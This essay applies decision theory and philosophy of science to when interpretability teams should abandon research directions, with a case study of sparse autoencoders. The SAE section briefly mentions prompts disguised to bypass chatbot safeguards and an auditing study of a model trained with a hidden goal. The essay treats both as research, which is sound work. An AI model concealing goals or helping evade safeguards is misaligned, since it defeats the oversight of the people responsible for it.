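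This result requires conditions that research rarely meets. The team must know the probabilities of each outcome, the directions must be independent, and a direction must not change while nobody works on it. Interpretability directions share tools and models, so a result on one often changes the odds of another. New directions also appear unpredictably. A team can also pursue a direction without testing it first, which is like taking a box unopened. With that option, the Gittins policy is no longer optimal, and finding the best policy is computationally intractable in general. But Scully and Terenin report that policies based on the index perform well in some problems with correlated options, so the index may still be a useful rough guide.

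There is some evidence that exploration helps real laboratories. *Exploit or Explore?* studied structural biology labs that were working out the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. In simulations where the labs did not explore, their output and citations fell substantially. However, those labs worked on very many similar projects, so they could learn how often a given kind of attempt succeeded. Interpretability teams have far fewer comparable projects to learn from.

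*Successive halving* needs no probabilities at all. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, used it to choose settings for training machine-learning models. The procedure divides a budget equally among the rounds, gives every surviving option the same share of a round, and then discards the worse half. With n options there are log₂ n rounds, rounded up. A lab with eight directions and 24 researcher-months would have three rounds:

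- eight directions for one month each
- four for two months each
- two for four months each.

The winner receives seven months in all, while half the directions get only one. This risks dropping a direction that starts slowly but would have done best. Jamieson and Talwalkar assume that each option's score eventually settles, but not that anyone knows how fast, so nobody can ever rule an option out, because it might still improve. Comparing two options is safe once each score differs from its final value by less than half the gap between the two final values, but a team does not know in advance when that will be. If options take a long time to separate, *Hyperband* (2016) recommends starting with fewer of them and running each for longer. Since the time needed is unknown, its algorithm repeats successive halving with different numbers of starting options.

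Successive halving also needs a common score. A lab can compare two training runs by their error, but no single score lets it compare a method for detecting deception with one for explaining arithmetic. If it ranks them by how good their early results look, it will favour directions that are easy to demonstrate.

### Which experiment to run first

A team that has chosen a direction still has to decide which part to test first. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt considers projects in which several parts must all work. Many people do the easy parts first, and they waste that work if the hard part turns out to be impossible. Starting with the hardest part can also be a mistake, because it may take very long. Steinhardt recommends starting with whatever yields the most information per unit of time.

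One way to apply the rule is to estimate the time saved if a part fails. Suppose an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. Doing the easy task first saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average, and doing the hard one first saves 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes. This assumes that failure becomes apparent only at the end of a task. If failure can become apparent at any moment, the team should instead rank the tasks by failure rate:

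λ = ln(1/p) / T

where p is the probability of success and T is the time the task takes. The rates are 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard task should now come first, though only just.

Steinhardt goes further and recommends looking for a quick way to learn whether a part is feasible before doing it properly. One way is to replace the part with a version that cheats, which gives a ceiling on how well the design could perform. A team that hopes to build a detector from SAE features could first give the detector concepts that people have labelled by hand. If it still performs badly, a better SAE probably won't fix this design, and the team has learned this without training one.

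The rule does not justify abandoning a direction as soon as a quick experiment fails. After one failure, Steinhardt would say that a tiny fraction of the possible implementations failed, and would look for the reason before deciding about the whole approach. Pessimism is a good reason to try to show that an approach cannot work, but it is not proof. This advice is based on personal experience. Steinhardt went from little progress in over a year to finishing a project about every four months, and says that other changes also helped.

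### Deadlines

A deadline lowers the value of a slow direction even if the team remains just as confident that the direction is good. In the worked example, if a good direction has only a 50% chance of producing results in time to be useful, its expected value falls from 100 to 50, and the team should stop after one failure instead of two. If the chance is 25%, the team should not run even the first test. A direction known to be good would then be worth only 2 more than the alternative, and the chance that this one is good is just 20%, so no test is worth more than 0.4. This is one reason a team such as Anthropic's, which wants results within about 18 months, can reasonably drop work that a university group should continue.

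Delay lowers the value of a test even without a fixed deadline. *Schedules and Prioritization* (2026) gives a version of Pandora's rule that multiplies everything after a test by a discount factor. If the test in the example takes so long that later payoffs lose a fifth of their value, its reservation value falls from 47.5 to about 23.

Time spent without success can itself be discouraging evidence. Scully and Terenin give a form of the Gittins index for jobs of unknown length. It divides the expected time spent up to some cut-off by the probability of finishing by then, and uses the cut-off with the lowest ratio. Suppose a direction has a 30% chance of working within three months and will otherwise take 24. The ratio for a three-month cut-off is 3/0.3 = 10 months per success, which may make the direction worth trying. If the three months pass without success, the direction needs 21 more,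 so its priority should fall sharply. The same reasoning supports short limits on exploration, such as two weeks, in areas where good ideas tend to show promise early, but such limits would be a poor guide where good ideas develop slowly.

### Cheap experiments run by AI agents

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can greatly reduce the cost of a test. If each test in the worked example cost 0.1 instead of 1, the team should stop after four straight failures rather than two. Lower costs would also make it worth retesting directions that people dropped because another attempt cost too much.

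That holds only if the cheap test is about as good as the expensive one. A test that costs 0.1 but detects only 40% of good directions is worth 12.2 on its first use, compared with 17.5 for the original. When it fails, confidence in the direction should fall from 20% to 14%, not to 5%. Repeating the test helps only if its errors are independent, which they aren't when an agent reuses the same flawed design.

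Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that agents rejected good hypotheses after small, underpowered tests. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. One paper was about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers. But because they started with their most ambitious idea and gave up on ideas too early, they ended up with their weakest. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

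The original researchers rejected both resulting papers. One of them, Viet Nguyen, objected that after a few signals inside a model failed, the agent concluded that no internal signal could work. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written them. Repeating one experiment with a different model and software produced similar failures. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models may do better. More money alone would not have helped, because the agents did not spend what they had.

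Agents show a similar mixture of skill and poor judgement in interpretability. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding the SAE feature for a given concept among about 131,000 in a language model. At finding features that separated the concept from similar text, the best agent scored 93 out of 100, close to the 99 for expert-chosen features. At finding features that steered the model's output towards the concept, the best score was 31, compared with 58 for expert-chosen features. Some agents designed good tests and then misread them. Claude Opus 5 read one test correctly while looking for a feature for the animal "cat". It tried the phrase "Copycat killer", saw that its candidate responded to the letters, and rejected it. But on another task, it chose a feature for Portuguese text even though the feature responded more strongly to the English sentence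 the agent was using as a control.

Agents may be more dependable as checkers. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a system that examines the code and data behind interpretability papers. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and raised 51 issues that they had missed. However, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that apparent agreement with human explanations made an agent system look competitive while hiding deeper problems with this way of scoring. For now, the safest way to save effort is to have agents run and check many experiments while people decide beforehand how large each test must be and what a failure would mean.

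### Pausing with a condition for restarting

A team that stops work on a direction can keep the option of returning to it later. For example, the team whose three failures with one shared tool left its confidence at 16% moves to the alternative worth 8. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody builds a better tool within a year, and that a test with the new tool would be as accurate as the one in the worked example. If the tool is built, returning to run that test would be worth 14.9, or 6.9 more than another project worth 8. The option is worth about 0.3 × 6.9 = 2.1 today, less a discount for the wait. Keeping it requires little more than storing the code and notes and having someone watch for the tool.

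A team is more likely to return to a paused direction if it has stated a condition for doing so. A team following the Gittins policy assumes that an idle direction does not change, so it has no reason to revisit one unless its other options get worse. But other people's work can improve a paused direction, and a team that has moved on may not notice. A useful condition specifies a measurable event and a date for checking. A team that paused work on SAEs might agree to return if a new version recovers at least half of the known features in synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues found that existing SAEs recovered 9%. This condition would be easier to check than the one Smith and colleagues gave.

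The option has little value when nothing likely to change could explain the failures. If the tool passed its positive control and two independent tests still failed, confidence is about 1.2%, and one more test with an equally good tool would not be worth running. The team should abandon the direction and publish what it tried, so that anyone with a different reason for optimism can build on that work.

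## Why a field may keep a direction that most researchers should leave

A team can be right both to leave a direction and to hope that someone else stays. The calculations so far cover only one team and its best alternative. But a field has many researchers, and the tenth person on a promising method may add less than the first person on an unpromising one.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

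Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists can always save a core theory by blaming other assumptions, but he thought some rescues were better than others. He proposed judging a *research programme*, a series of theories that share a "hard core" while scientists change the assumptions around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that a programme is *progressive* if each new version yields predictions that its predecessors and rivals did not, and some of those predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if new versions yield no new predictions, or only ones that keep failing. Newton's programme progressed, for example, when Halley used it to predict when and where a comet would return decades later. Lakatos's favourite example of degeneration was Marxism, whose supporters explained only afterwards why the first socialist revolution had happened in backward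 Russia.

Lakatos and Elie Zahar later allowed a known fact to count as a new prediction, provided that nobody had designed the programme to explain it. Einstein therefore gets credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, although astronomers already knew that it departed from Newtonian predictions. By this standard, a larger SAE is a progressive repair if researchers use it to predict some unexpected behaviour of a model and then observe that behaviour. If the larger SAE only improves the score that critics complained about, the programme is degenerating.

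Lakatos insisted that degenerating research programmes can recover, and one of his own examples did. In 1974 his student Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the attempt to explain them by heredity. Thirteen years later, Flynn reported large differences in IQ scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain.

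Paul Feyerabend saw that this possibility of recovery undermined the scheme as advice. He argued in a chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970) that the standard has practical force only with a time limit. But any limit would end some programmes that were about to recover, and without one a scientist can always wait a little longer. Lakatos replied that his task was to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists or funders. In his view, scientists may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its failures. Feyerabend thought this was hardly different from "anything goes", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still calls the dilemma an open problem.

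A team can instead base its time limit on the value of its alternatives. The team in the earlier example stopped after two failures because it had other work worth 8. A team with less valuable alternatives should stop later, so no single limit suits a whole field. Lakatos's demand for honesty is still useful, because people deciding whether to join or fund a struggling direction need to know what its supporters predicted, when they predicted it and what happened.

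### Worth believing and worth working on

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between *accepting* a theory and *pursuing* it, two decisions that scientists often confuse. Accepting a theory means relying on it, for example when judging whether a drug is safe enough to give to volunteers, while pursuing it means working on it. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* quotes Laudan's remark that scientists often pursue theories that are "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". Similarly, an AI company could refuse to rely on SAEs when deciding whether a model is safe to release but still pay someone to improve them.

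Laudan judges whether to accept a theory by how many problems it has solved and how much those problems matter. He judges whether to pursue a research tradition by how fast it is solving problems, which gives a young tradition a chance against an established one. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised this test for pursuit, particularly as it applies to cognitive science. The test also has a drawback for a field, because if everyone pursues the tradition that is progressing fastest, they all end up in the same one.

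Philosophers have since proposed other signs that an idea is worth pursuing. *Rationally warranted promise* lists several, including how empirically fertile the idea is, whether its concepts are viable and whether it could become coherent. Nyrup instead treats choosing which ideas to pursue as a problem in decision theory, building on Charles Peirce's "economy of research". This approach is closer to the calculations in the previous section and has the advantage of explicitly counting the resources an idea would take to pursue.

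Some apparent disagreements may arise because researchers are answering different questions. In *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, Lichtenstein (2021) distinguishes a theory's success from its pursuit-worthiness and points out that "theory choice" can refer to either. A critic who lists the failures of SAEs and a defender who lists ideas for fixing them might both be right.

### Ten researchers and two directions

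Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that one experiment by Lavoisier lowers the support for the phlogiston theory of burning from 0.51 to 0.49. If each chemist works only on the better-supported theory, the entire profession switches theories at once because of this small change. Kitcher argues that a sensible planner would keep some chemists on each theory both before and after the experiment.

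His model can be applied to ten interpretability researchers and two directions. Suppose that n researchers give a direction this chance of success:

chance = a(1 − e^(−0.3n))

Here a is the chance that the direction would succeed with unlimited staff. Each extra researcher closes about 26% of the gap between the current chance of success and a, so the first person adds the most. If a is 0.5 for the stronger direction and 0.2 for the weaker one, the tenth person on the stronger direction raises its chance by 0.9 percentage points, while the first person on the weaker one raises its chance by 5.2 points.

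The best split is the one at which an extra person would add equally much to either direction. Kitcher gives the formula for the number on the stronger direction:

n₁ = (kN + ln a₁ − ln a₂) / 2k

With N = 10 researchers and k = 0.3, this puts about 6.5 researchers on the stronger direction and 3.5 on the weaker. If bad news then cuts the weaker direction's a from 0.2 to 0.05, roughly the effect of failing the strong test described earlier, the best split becomes 8.8 to 1.2, or about nine to one. The formula assigns no one to the weaker direction only when its a falls below about 0.025. In practice, because researchers can't be split into fractions, the last one should leave when a falls below about 0.034.

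| Weaker direction's a | Best split in whole people | Sum of the two chances | Sum if all ten join the stronger direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 7 and 3 | 55.7% | 47.5% |
| 0.05 | 9 and 1 | 47.9% | 47.5% |
| 0.02 | 10 and 0 | 47.5% | 47.5% |

The example maximises the sum of the two chances, which is the right aim if only one direction can succeed, as Kitcher assumes for simplicity, or if a second success is worth as much as the first. If the two outcomes are independent and a second success adds nothing, the last researcher should leave at about 0.063, so nobody should stay at 0.05. This sensitivity to assumptions is a reason for caution. Michael Weisberg, in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes work with Ryan Muldoon criticising Kitcher's model and a related one by Michael Strevens. The case for keeping three people at 0.2 is solid, but the case for keeping one at 0.05 is weaker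 because the gain is only 0.4 percentage points.

The cut-off also depends on the size of the field. With twenty researchers and the same two directions, one researcher should stay on the weaker direction until its value of *a* falls to about 0.002, because a twentieth person on the stronger one would add almost nothing. In a real field, that person could also start a third direction.

Researchers competing with each other can produce some of this spread without a planner. If success brings a prize, and everyone on the successful direction is equally likely to win it, each of ten researchers on the stronger direction has a 4.8% chance. One of them could raise that to 5.2% by moving alone to the weaker direction, but a second would gain nothing by following. They therefore split nine to one, which raises the sum of the two directions' chances of success to 51.8%, about half of the possible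 improvement. After the bad news, the lone researcher's chance of the prize drops to 1.3%, so they would do better to rejoin the others, leaving nobody on the weaker direction.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that science rewards only the first discoverer because this distributes effort among research programmes in a way that benefits society. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this defence assumes that findings replicate, while the rule discourages researchers from checking whether they do. The same incentive would discourage researchers from repeating a negative result that had led others to abandon a direction.

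Some directions need several researchers before they produce much. In Kitcher's example, five people are enough to give a direction its full chance of success, but one person gives it only about 10% of that chance and two give it 35%. A lone researcher therefore has little reason to stay or to return. Kitcher proposes that laboratories move several people together.

### "I should leave" and "everyone should leave"

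After the bad news in the example, two of the three researchers on the weaker direction should leave and one should stay, though all three have seen the same evidence and may agree about every number. The claim that a particular researcher should leave is therefore different from the claim that everyone should, and it needs different evidence.

A researcher deciding whether to leave a direction needs to compare what they would contribute by staying with what they would contribute elsewhere, and that comparison depends on how many others are staying. If the direction is crowded, modestly disappointing results can be enough reason to leave. Smith and colleagues made this kind of judgement when they said the field had over-invested in SAEs, and their view is compatible with some people continuing to work on them.

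Everyone should leave a direction only if it is not worth even one researcher's time. Losing to a baseline on one task rarely shows that. A second independent failure on the strong test, with a tool that had passed its positive control, would be stronger evidence. In the earlier example, two such failures lowered confidence to about 1.2%, below the cut-off for ten researchers under either assumption about the value of a second success. A sound argument that no version of the method could work would also be enough.

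The cut-off also depends on how valuable success would be. If success in the weaker direction would be twice as valuable as success in the stronger one, the weaker direction's cut-off halves. People who agree about the evidence may therefore still disagree about whether anyone should continue, because they value success differently.

### When everyone leaves on the same signal

A field can lose a good direction because its members share discouraging results quickly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in simulations, which *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes and repeats. Simulated researchers choose between option A, which they know succeeds 50% of the time, and option B, which succeeds 50.1% of the time. They know only that B's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, each researcher tries the option they think is better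 1,000 times, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.

If an unlucky run of results convinces everybody that B is worse, nobody tries it again, so nobody discovers the mistake. This is the hot stove effect across a whole community. Zollman found that groups in which everyone saw everyone's results made this mistake more often than groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw the results of only two others. In the ring, a misleading batch of data reached few people at once, so somebody usually kept testing B. However, groups arranged in a ring took longer to agree.

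Rosenstock and colleagues tested a much wider range of settings, running at least 10,000 simulations for each, and found the benefit in only a small part of that range. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when B succeeded 51% of the time and vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank as the group grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group chose correctly in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring always chose correctly but took 1,977 rounds. Sharing less helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and two options of nearly equal merit.

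Some interpretability directions may meet all three conditions, since a handful of teams may be comparing similar methods on a few models. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which settings real communities resemble. They also point out that withholding data is an odd way to fix a shortage of data. It is better to require more evidence before dropping an option, or to have some researchers keep testing it when it looks worse. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, agrees that variety matters mainly on hard problems. He also reports laboratory experiments in which groups sometimes solved search problems better when their members shared less.

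Historical support for the effect is thin. The usual example is the hypothesis that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Researchers supposedly abandoned it after Palmer's large 1954 study, which used a method unsuited to detecting the relevant kind of bacteria, found none in the stomach. Warren and Marshall revived the hypothesis in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. But *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) analysed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the hypothesis.

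The ulcer case is still an example of premature abandonment, but it had different causes. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not replicate their results. Meanwhile, treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. The failures were much stronger evidence against particular bacteria than against the general idea that bacteria cause ulcers, which is the problem Duhem described. Radomski and colleagues add that other historical examples of harm from sharing results too widely may be hard to find.

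A more familiar danger, the *information cascade*, arises when people share their decisions without the evidence behind them. Zollman illustrates it with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles and then announces which colour they think is more common. If you are fourth, have drawn two blue marbles and one red, and have heard three people say "red", you should probably say "red" too. But the third person would have said "red" after almost any draw, so you learned very little from that announcement. Everyone after you reasons the same way, and the group can settle on the wrong colour even if most of the marbles drawn were blue.

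If three laboratories leave a direction one after another, the second and third may be following the first, so the three decisions may reflect only one laboratory's evidence. In experiments, people tend to give the later decisions in such a sequence too much weight. Laboratories can reduce the risk of this mistake by publishing their results along with their decisions, and by writing down their own estimates before they hear what others have decided.

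Researchers who leave a direction need not all move to the same new one. *Better than Best* reports simulations in which groups whose members switched to a randomly chosen option that was better than their current one could outperform groups whose members always switched to the best option they knew of. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already take different approaches to interpretability, which gives the field some variety without anyone arranging it.

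### Who should stay

The people who stay should be those who lose least by staying or have the most to add. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, notes that something is always lost when a scientist moves from one method to another. So someone who has spent years building tools for a direction may be a better choice to stay than a new student, who can learn any method. But that person may also be the least willing to admit failure, which makes it more important to keep an honest record of the direction's successes and failures, as Lakatos recommended.

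A team with a specific explanation for the failures is better suited to continue than one that is only optimistic. For example, a team that thinks a faulty training method caused the failures, and knows how to replace it, can run a test that other teams cannot. Teams without a near deadline, such as university groups, are also better placed to continue. If the direction needs several people working together, one group of five is more useful than five people in different places.

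If researchers each choose for themselves, too few will probably stay on a less promising direction, because those who stay give up work on a better option while everybody benefits from their results. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) compares ways to keep researchers working on several approaches for long enough without preventing eventual agreement. One promising way is for funders to coordinate which topics people work on. A funder can see how many teams remain on a direction and can pay one to continue even if nobody believes that direction is the best available.

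Stubbornness sometimes has the same effect by accident. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift after geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, and he was eventually proved right. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston, a theory that turned out to be wrong, for longer than was probably reasonable. Kitcher thinks chemistry was better off for his persistence too, because it gave the old theory every chance to succeed and took only a few people's work.

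## Sparse autoencoders: controlled tests and the decision to cut back

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to other work, even though it had spent much of 2024 improving them and had released Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs that other researchers used. The team published the experiments behind this decision and its doubts about them, so outsiders can check its reasoning.

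### High hopes and uninformative scores

An SAE copies a model's activations while using as few dictionary entries as it can. The simplest version learns by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x is the list of activations, x̂ is the SAE's copy, z lists how active each entry is, and a larger λ pushes more of those numbers to zero. Nothing in the formula refers to concepts, so it was exciting that many entries seemed to match one. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recall that early SAEs for a small language model had entries for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. By 2024 researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer. Google DeepMind's researchers hoped for a readable version of any activation, which would have made much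 of the rest of interpretability far easier.

Researchers mostly compared SAEs by how closely their reconstructions matched the model's original activations for a given number of active entries. The usual way of reporting these scores made SAEs look better than they were. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a leading SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda broadly agreed, though he thought it was hard to convert worse predictions into an equivalent loss of computing power, and added that nobody really knew how to judge an SAE's quality.

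Korznikov and colleagues showed with synthetic data that a closer copy would not have settled the question either. They built each artificial activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding about 20 of 3,200 possible features. A few features were common and most were rare. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three common types recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%, so the recovery rate of about 9% does not apply to SAEs in general.

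Almost all the features the SAEs found were common ones. Training averages the error over all the data, so learning a feature that appears once in 100,000 inputs barely reduces the average. This bias is worrying if you are looking for something rare, such as a plan to deceive somebody. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, another type of SAE, recovered three of 3,200.

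TopK keeps a fixed number of entries active for every input. The researchers knew the right number for this experiment, but nobody knows it for a real language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites another synthetic experiment in which TopK's recovery dropped from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active entries rose from 20 to 50.

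Other standard scores are not much more informative. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while holding parts of the SAEs at, or close to, their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing single facts. The closest matches came from a version that let each dictionary direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves room for substantial learning. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score fell to about 0.6 and the SAEs reconstructed the model's activations much less accurately. So training does improve SAEs, but a high interpretability score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not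 of the method itself.

### Detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious aims, they should already let people do something new. The team wanted an objectively scored task that people cared about for reasons unrelated to interpretability, and where SAEs might have an advantage. They chose the task of detecting when a user asks a chatbot for help with something harmful.

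An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, including ones that only reflect coincidences in the training data. Smith and colleagues predicted that a probe limited to a few SAE features would have to rely on the relevant concepts, and would therefore generalize better to unfamiliar prompts. They took activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, with 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation, and 3,850 *out-of-distribution* examples from different datasets.

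To make the task harder, they disguised some harmful requests with wording meant to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. They also made some alarming prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. They kept some of these tricks for the out-of-distribution set, so the detectors were not trained on them. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

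| Detector | Training data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Much worse than the linear probe | Worse, though the best feature came close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE features | Almost perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's copy | About 0.001 below the probe on the activations | 0.04 to 0.05 below it |

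The probes that used a few SAE features lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, while the ordinary probe lost almost none. The team had predicted the opposite.

Smith and colleagues first suspected that the problem lay in the particular SAEs they had used rather than in the method. The Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models had been trained on general text instead of conversations, so they might have lacked the right features. The team trained some new SAEs from scratch on conversations and finetuned others by continuing the training of existing ones. Both changes helped, but finetuning closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe. Several further variations made no clear difference, although the team admitted that its measurements might have been too noisy to show one.

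The last row of the table partly answers Marks's objection that the detectors used few features and so might have failed even with a perfect SAE. A probe on the SAE's copy of the activations can use everything the SAE preserved. It still did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activations, so the SAEs must have discarded some information that mattered. The objection can therefore explain at most part of the gap.

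### Tests of probing, steering and unlearning

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. To imitate a practitioner, they tried five ordinary methods on each task, picked the one that did best on validation data, and tested it on fresh data. They then repeated this with SAE probes as an added option. An SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average score on fresh data fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the score because a method sometimes does best on validation data by luck.

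Kantamneni and colleagues had not expected SAE probes to beat ordinary probes when data was plentiful and clean, so they tried training sets as small as two examples, sets with as few as 5% positive examples, and sets with up to half the labels flipped at random. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain under any of these conditions. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language, they often did worse than an ordinary probe. The core results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B, a different company's model with a different set of SAEs.

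Better baselines also weakened an earlier positive result. Researchers at Anthropic had found that SAE probes had a slight advantage at detecting biology-related misuse when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this technique on their own tasks and found that it could beat ordinary probes that used only the last word, but did not consistently beat ordinary probes that also used the whole prompt.

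The main test of steering was AxBench, by Wu and colleagues (2025), which Peng and colleagues summarise. Wu and colleagues steered a small Gemma model towards each of 500 concepts by turning up the SAE feature that best predicted the concept's presence in text. A language model then judged whether each response was fluent, answered the user and included the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than steering with the SAE feature, and so did finetuning the model. Four simpler methods also beat the SAE at detecting the concepts.

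That way of choosing features may have put SAEs at a disadvantage, because a feature that activates on a concept does not always make the model talk about it. Peng and colleagues cite later work by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, whose title describes SAEs as good for steering "if you select the right features". But SAEs have continued to do worse in comparisons of this kind. In a 2026 benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, a direction computed from the original activations scored 84.5 and one computed from SAE features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole difference.

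Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried *unlearning*, or removing particular knowledge from a model, by holding features related to biological weapons at fixed values. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this worked less well than existing methods. Newer versions intervene only when a classifier flags the input, or use the SAE to guide a permanent change to the model's weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a fair comparison of these versions would have to test them on removing the same knowledge and preserving the same abilities, with the same attempts to restore the removed knowledge.

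The tests in these four papers are not fully independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both the harmful-intent test and the 113-task study, and Conmy worked on both the harmful-intent and unlearning tests. The harmful-intent test and most of the 113-task study also used SAEs from Gemma Scope, so a flaw in those SAEs could have affected both, though the Llama results make that less likely. In every test, the researchers also named the concept in advance and then looked for it in the SAE.

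### Finding what nobody thought to look for

SAEs did better when the researchers did not know what they were looking for. During the harmful-intent project, Smith and colleagues inspected the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, and noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by detecting questions. The team corrected the data, which presumably helped the ordinary probes too, so the final comparison may understate what SAEs contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the passages that activated it most.

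In a more demanding exercise, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to identify it. Google DeepMind counts extracting a hidden goal among the real successes of SAEs. This evidence is valuable because the experimenters knew the right answer, as in a positive control, and because the exercise resembles work that safety researchers want done. However, a goal deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

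Peng and colleagues generalise from cases like these. They argue that SAEs are weak at acting on known concepts and strong at discovering unknown ones. One of their main examples is work by Movva and colleagues on what makes people click on news headlines. The method has three steps:

- train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines
- select the features that predict how many people click
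- have a language model describe each selected feature in words.

Each description then serves as a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain theme attract more readers. The SAE produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. In another example, from Anthropic, a model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before it began the next line, which ended in that word. The model had apparently planned its rhyme, and experiments that altered its activations supported this.

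This pattern is reasonable to expect because an SAE gives researchers thousands of candidate concepts, and they can check the promising ones by other means. A feature for protests that misses half the headlines about protests is too unreliable to use as a detector, but it can still suggest a correct hypothesis about protests, which a person can test by labelling the headlines directly.

The argument has weaknesses. Peng and colleagues drew the distinction after most of the results were in, so its fit with them is weak evidence for it. Movva is also one of the people making the argument. And a simple method did about as well as SAEs at finding flaws in a dataset, which is a discovery task. Still, the DeepMind team came to much the same view from its own experience. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda calls SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses and says they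 do worse than simple methods when people already know the concept they want.

### How several failures added up

Smith and colleagues called their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They decided to cut back because the tests of probing, steering and unlearning had all been discouraging, while clear successes were scarce. One exception they mention is a study that used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, but they thought an SAE would probably capture such a simple concept easily. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing successes should not have been so hard to find.

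This reasoning supports cutting back but not giving up, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that a transformative method would beat the baselines on half of all sensible tasks, and an occasionally useful one on a tenth. The transformative method would then fail four independent tests in a row 6% of the time, and the occasionally useful one 66% of the time. Four failures should therefore lower the odds that SAEs are transformative, rather than occasionally useful, by a factor of about ten. A useless method would always fail all four tests, so the odds that SAEs are occasionally useful, rather than useless, should fall by only a third. Because the real tests shared researchers and tools, both changes should be smaller.

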